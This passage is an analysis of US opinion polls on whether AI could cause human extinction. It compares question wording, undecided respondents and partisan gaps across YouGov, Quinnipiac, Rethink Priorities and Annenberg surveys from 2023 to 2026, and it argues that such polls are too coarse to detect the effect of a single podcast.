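YouGov found 45% concerned in April 2026, and Quinnipiac found 73% in September. Some of the difference probably reflects a real rise in concern, given the summer's news, but the pollsters also asked different questions.

YouGov asked whether AI *will cause* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems *could potentially threaten* human survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can easily be concerned about a potential threat, but may worry less about an outcome she doesn't expect.

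The pollsters also treated undecided people differently. In YouGov's poll, 18% said they weren't sure, while only about 2% gave no answer in Quinnipiac's. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's 45% to 55% (45 ÷ 82). So ten of the 28 points between the two polls could come from the difference in how many people gave no opinion.

The effect of wording is easier to see in polls from a single month in 2023, because the news had little time to change between them. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults on April 14, three days after YouGov finished its second poll.

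| What people said in April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to do so | YouGov | 44% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

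All five figures can be right. Campaigners will want to quote the top row and accelerationists the bottom row, but a listener who hears only one of them gets a poor idea of what the public thinks. The ten-year figure is the closest match to Coxon's warning, which concerned this decade, though public opinion may well have changed since 2023.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list that also included nuclear war, an asteroid and a zombie apocalypse. Only 16% picked robots or AI, although 43% had said two months earlier that they were concerned about AI ending humanity. More Republicans (18%) than Democrats (12%) picked it. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats fewer choices for other causes, so the gap probably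 doesn't mean they feared AI less.

Some people also seem to express concern about whatever a pollster mentions. In April 2023, a quarter of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. AI came fifth of nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Before the poll named any causes, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, compared with 46% for AI alone. Those answers are inconsistent, because extinction by AI is one kind of extinction. Similarly, in early 2026 YouGov found 41% concerned about "a technology" ending humanity, a few points fewer than for AI a month later.

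The question still has some use despite these oddities. If a fixed number of people always say they are concerned, the poll overstates the level of concern, but changes over time are still informative.

Question order mattered less than critics expected. In the first YouGov poll, a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" came shortly before the one about extinction, and critics suspected that it had frightened people. In the second poll, YouGov moved the "profound risks" question to the end, allowed people to say extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about eight other threats. The result was again 46%. But the second poll also influenced people by first asking them when humanity might end, so the match doesn't prove that order never matters.

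The same poll also tested question wording by showing each person one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. The plain version got 57% support, a version that cited technology leaders' fears got 61%, and one that also gave their critics' arguments got 60%. With a little over 300 people per version, these results are effectively the same. The version citing the leaders' fears had got 69% in the first poll, a week earlier. That 8-point drop, with identical wording, was larger than any difference between the three versions. The letter calling for a pause may have been fresher news during the first poll, or the surrounding questions may have affected the answers.

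### Concern is not salience

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The poll also found that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2% who did both. So among voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity, about 2 in 27, or 7%, put AI among their top two issues, compared with about 4 in 73, or 5%, of other voters. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but voters who hold this belief are apparently hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

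Changing listeners' beliefs may not be enough to change their votes. If a podcast persuaded every listener that extinction was likely, and the new believers behaved like current ones, hardly any of them would vote differently.

Some voters who rank human extinction below grocery prices may have answered the extinction question without thinking about it much. Others may expect it in their great-grandchildren's time, or think a vote can't affect it. Jain and his colleagues argue that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change how much AI matters to voters.

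People also worry much more about other AI risks than about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% were *very* concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 63% about deepfakes, 54% about privacy and 45% about AI replacing human jobs.

The second-highest worry on the firm's list was "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", at 57%. Most people were probably thinking of computers that turn down loans or job applications, not of a superintelligence. But it is the closest item on the list to loss of control, and more people worried about it than about jobs. A speaker could start there and move on to loss of control without changing the subject, which is harder to do after starting with jobs.

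### Three explanations for the partisan gap

Each row of the next table compares the left with the right. A plus sign means the left was more worried.

| Interviews | Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI ending humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| August 14–16, 2025 | AI among three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% (Democrats) | 18% (Republicans) | −6 |
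| February 18–March 1, 2026 | A technology ending humanity | 46% (Democrats) | 37% (Republicans) | +9 |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | AI ending humanity | 52% (Democrats) | 48% (Republicans) | +4 |
| September 2026 | AI ending humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | +17 |
| September 18–21, 2026 | Risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% (Democrats) | 29% (Republicans) | +24 |

President Trump made his "hoax" remark on September 14, 2026. The first four rows are from before that date, and the last is from after it. YouGov's September figures on extinction could be from before or after the remark. Politico's poll was in the news by September 16, so most of its interviews probably took place before the remark.

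**Elite cues.** If Republicans took their view from Trump, they should have moved away from everybody else after he spoke. The survey for *The Economist*, which began four days later, fits that explanation, since independents, at 45%, were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. In April, by contrast, independents were well below both parties on extinction.

But the questions differ. People may call AI's risks very serious because of scams or electricity bills, and some Republicans may have taken a question about AI as one about whether they agreed with the president. The explanation fits the figures by ideology less well. If the hoax remark had made conservatives less afraid, their concern should have dropped, but it was within a point of its 2023 level. At most, a cue kept them from growing more worried along with liberals. Liberals had cues of their own, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's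 support for Coxon.

A firmer test would need the same question, put to Republicans in the same words, just before and just after September 14.

**Distrust of regulation.** People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution, so a conservative who expects AI safety to mean a new federal agency has a motive to think the danger is exaggerated. One problem with this explanation is that conservatives already distrusted federal agencies in 2023, when they were slightly more worried about extinction than liberals were.

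Republicans also don't seem especially hostile to rules for AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two surveys of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took both. In June and July 2026, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 53% in February and March. Only 9% said it had done too much, about the same as among Democrats (8%). Far more Democrats (80%) said it had done too little, while 31% of Republicans said it had done about the right amount. Some of those Republicans probably said so because they trust a Republican administration.

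Opposition to new data centres grew at least as fast among Republicans as among Democrats. In those four months, the share who opposed new ones in their area rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. As of mid-July, the parties were not moving in opposite directions on AI.

Distrust of regulation better explains disagreements over policy. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that party affected support for regulating AI, but not support for a pause. People who opposed a regulator because they thought AI was harmless should have opposed a pause too. Republicans seem to have objected to the regulator itself, much as Engagious's conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation".

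Democrats hear more about AI than Republicans do. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 48% of Democrats said they had heard a great deal or a lot about it, compared with 36% of Republicans. If news about AI frightens people, this difference would make Democrats more fearful than Republicans.

We can estimate how much of the gap this could explain by multiplying the difference in exposure by the effect of exposure. Suppose hearing a lot about AI raises the share of people who worry about extinction by 50 points, which is a huge effect. The 12-point difference in exposure would then make the parties differ by 0.12 × 50 = 6 points. That would account for the small gap of April 2026 but only about a third of the 17 points between liberals and conservatives. The difference in exposure was also 12 points in the late winter, so it can't have grown along with the gap.

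Differences in AI use don't explain the gap either. In 2023, people who often used AI tools were more likely to worry about extinction than people who never did (63% to 37%), but Republicans and Democrats used AI about equally in the summer of 2026.

The content of the news could matter more than the amount. A Democrat who watched CNN in September saw Anderson Cooper interview Coxon, while a Republican who read Townhall saw Coxon's story filed under "AI fearmongering". Both would tell a pollster they had heard a lot. The effect of content is hard to separate from the effect of elite cues, because hosts and editors give cues through the stories they choose and how they present them.

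Another possible explanation is that people worry more about the future when the other party holds the presidency. Joe Biden was president in 2023, when conservatives were the more worried group, and Trump was president in 2026. But by April 2026 Trump had been back in office for 14 months, and the parties still differed by only four points on extinction.

Of these explanations, elite cues combined with slanted coverage fit the timing best, because both intensified in September. This support is weak, since it comes from a few polls that asked different questions. All of these polls came out before Trump announced his AI task force in October and said in November that he didn't mind guardrails. If conservatives do follow his cues, their views may have changed again since then.

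### Too blunt to detect a broadcast

None of these polls isolates the effect of a podcast or radio show. Each records what people thought in a given week, after they had heard about AI from dozens of sources, and the pollsters didn't assign some people to listen to Beck and others not to.

The effect of even a very successful show would be hard to detect in polls. According to Pew, 22% of Republicans regularly get news from Joe Rogan's podcast, more than almost any researcher can hope to reach on a conservative programme. Suppose all of them heard an episode that raised the share of them worried about extinction by ten points, a bigger effect than Kestin and Soares measured on the average estimate of a willing audience at Harvard. Concern among all Republicans would rise by about two points (0.22 × 10), which is less than the margin of error of at least five points for Republicans in a typical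 poll.

So the flat trend among conservatives since 2023 doesn't show that the broadcasts failed, because they could have persuaded hundreds of thousands of people without visibly changing the poll results. To find out whether they did, a pollster would need the kind of panel that could test for a backfire against Coxon, and would compare regular listeners who heard a particular episode with those who happened to miss it.
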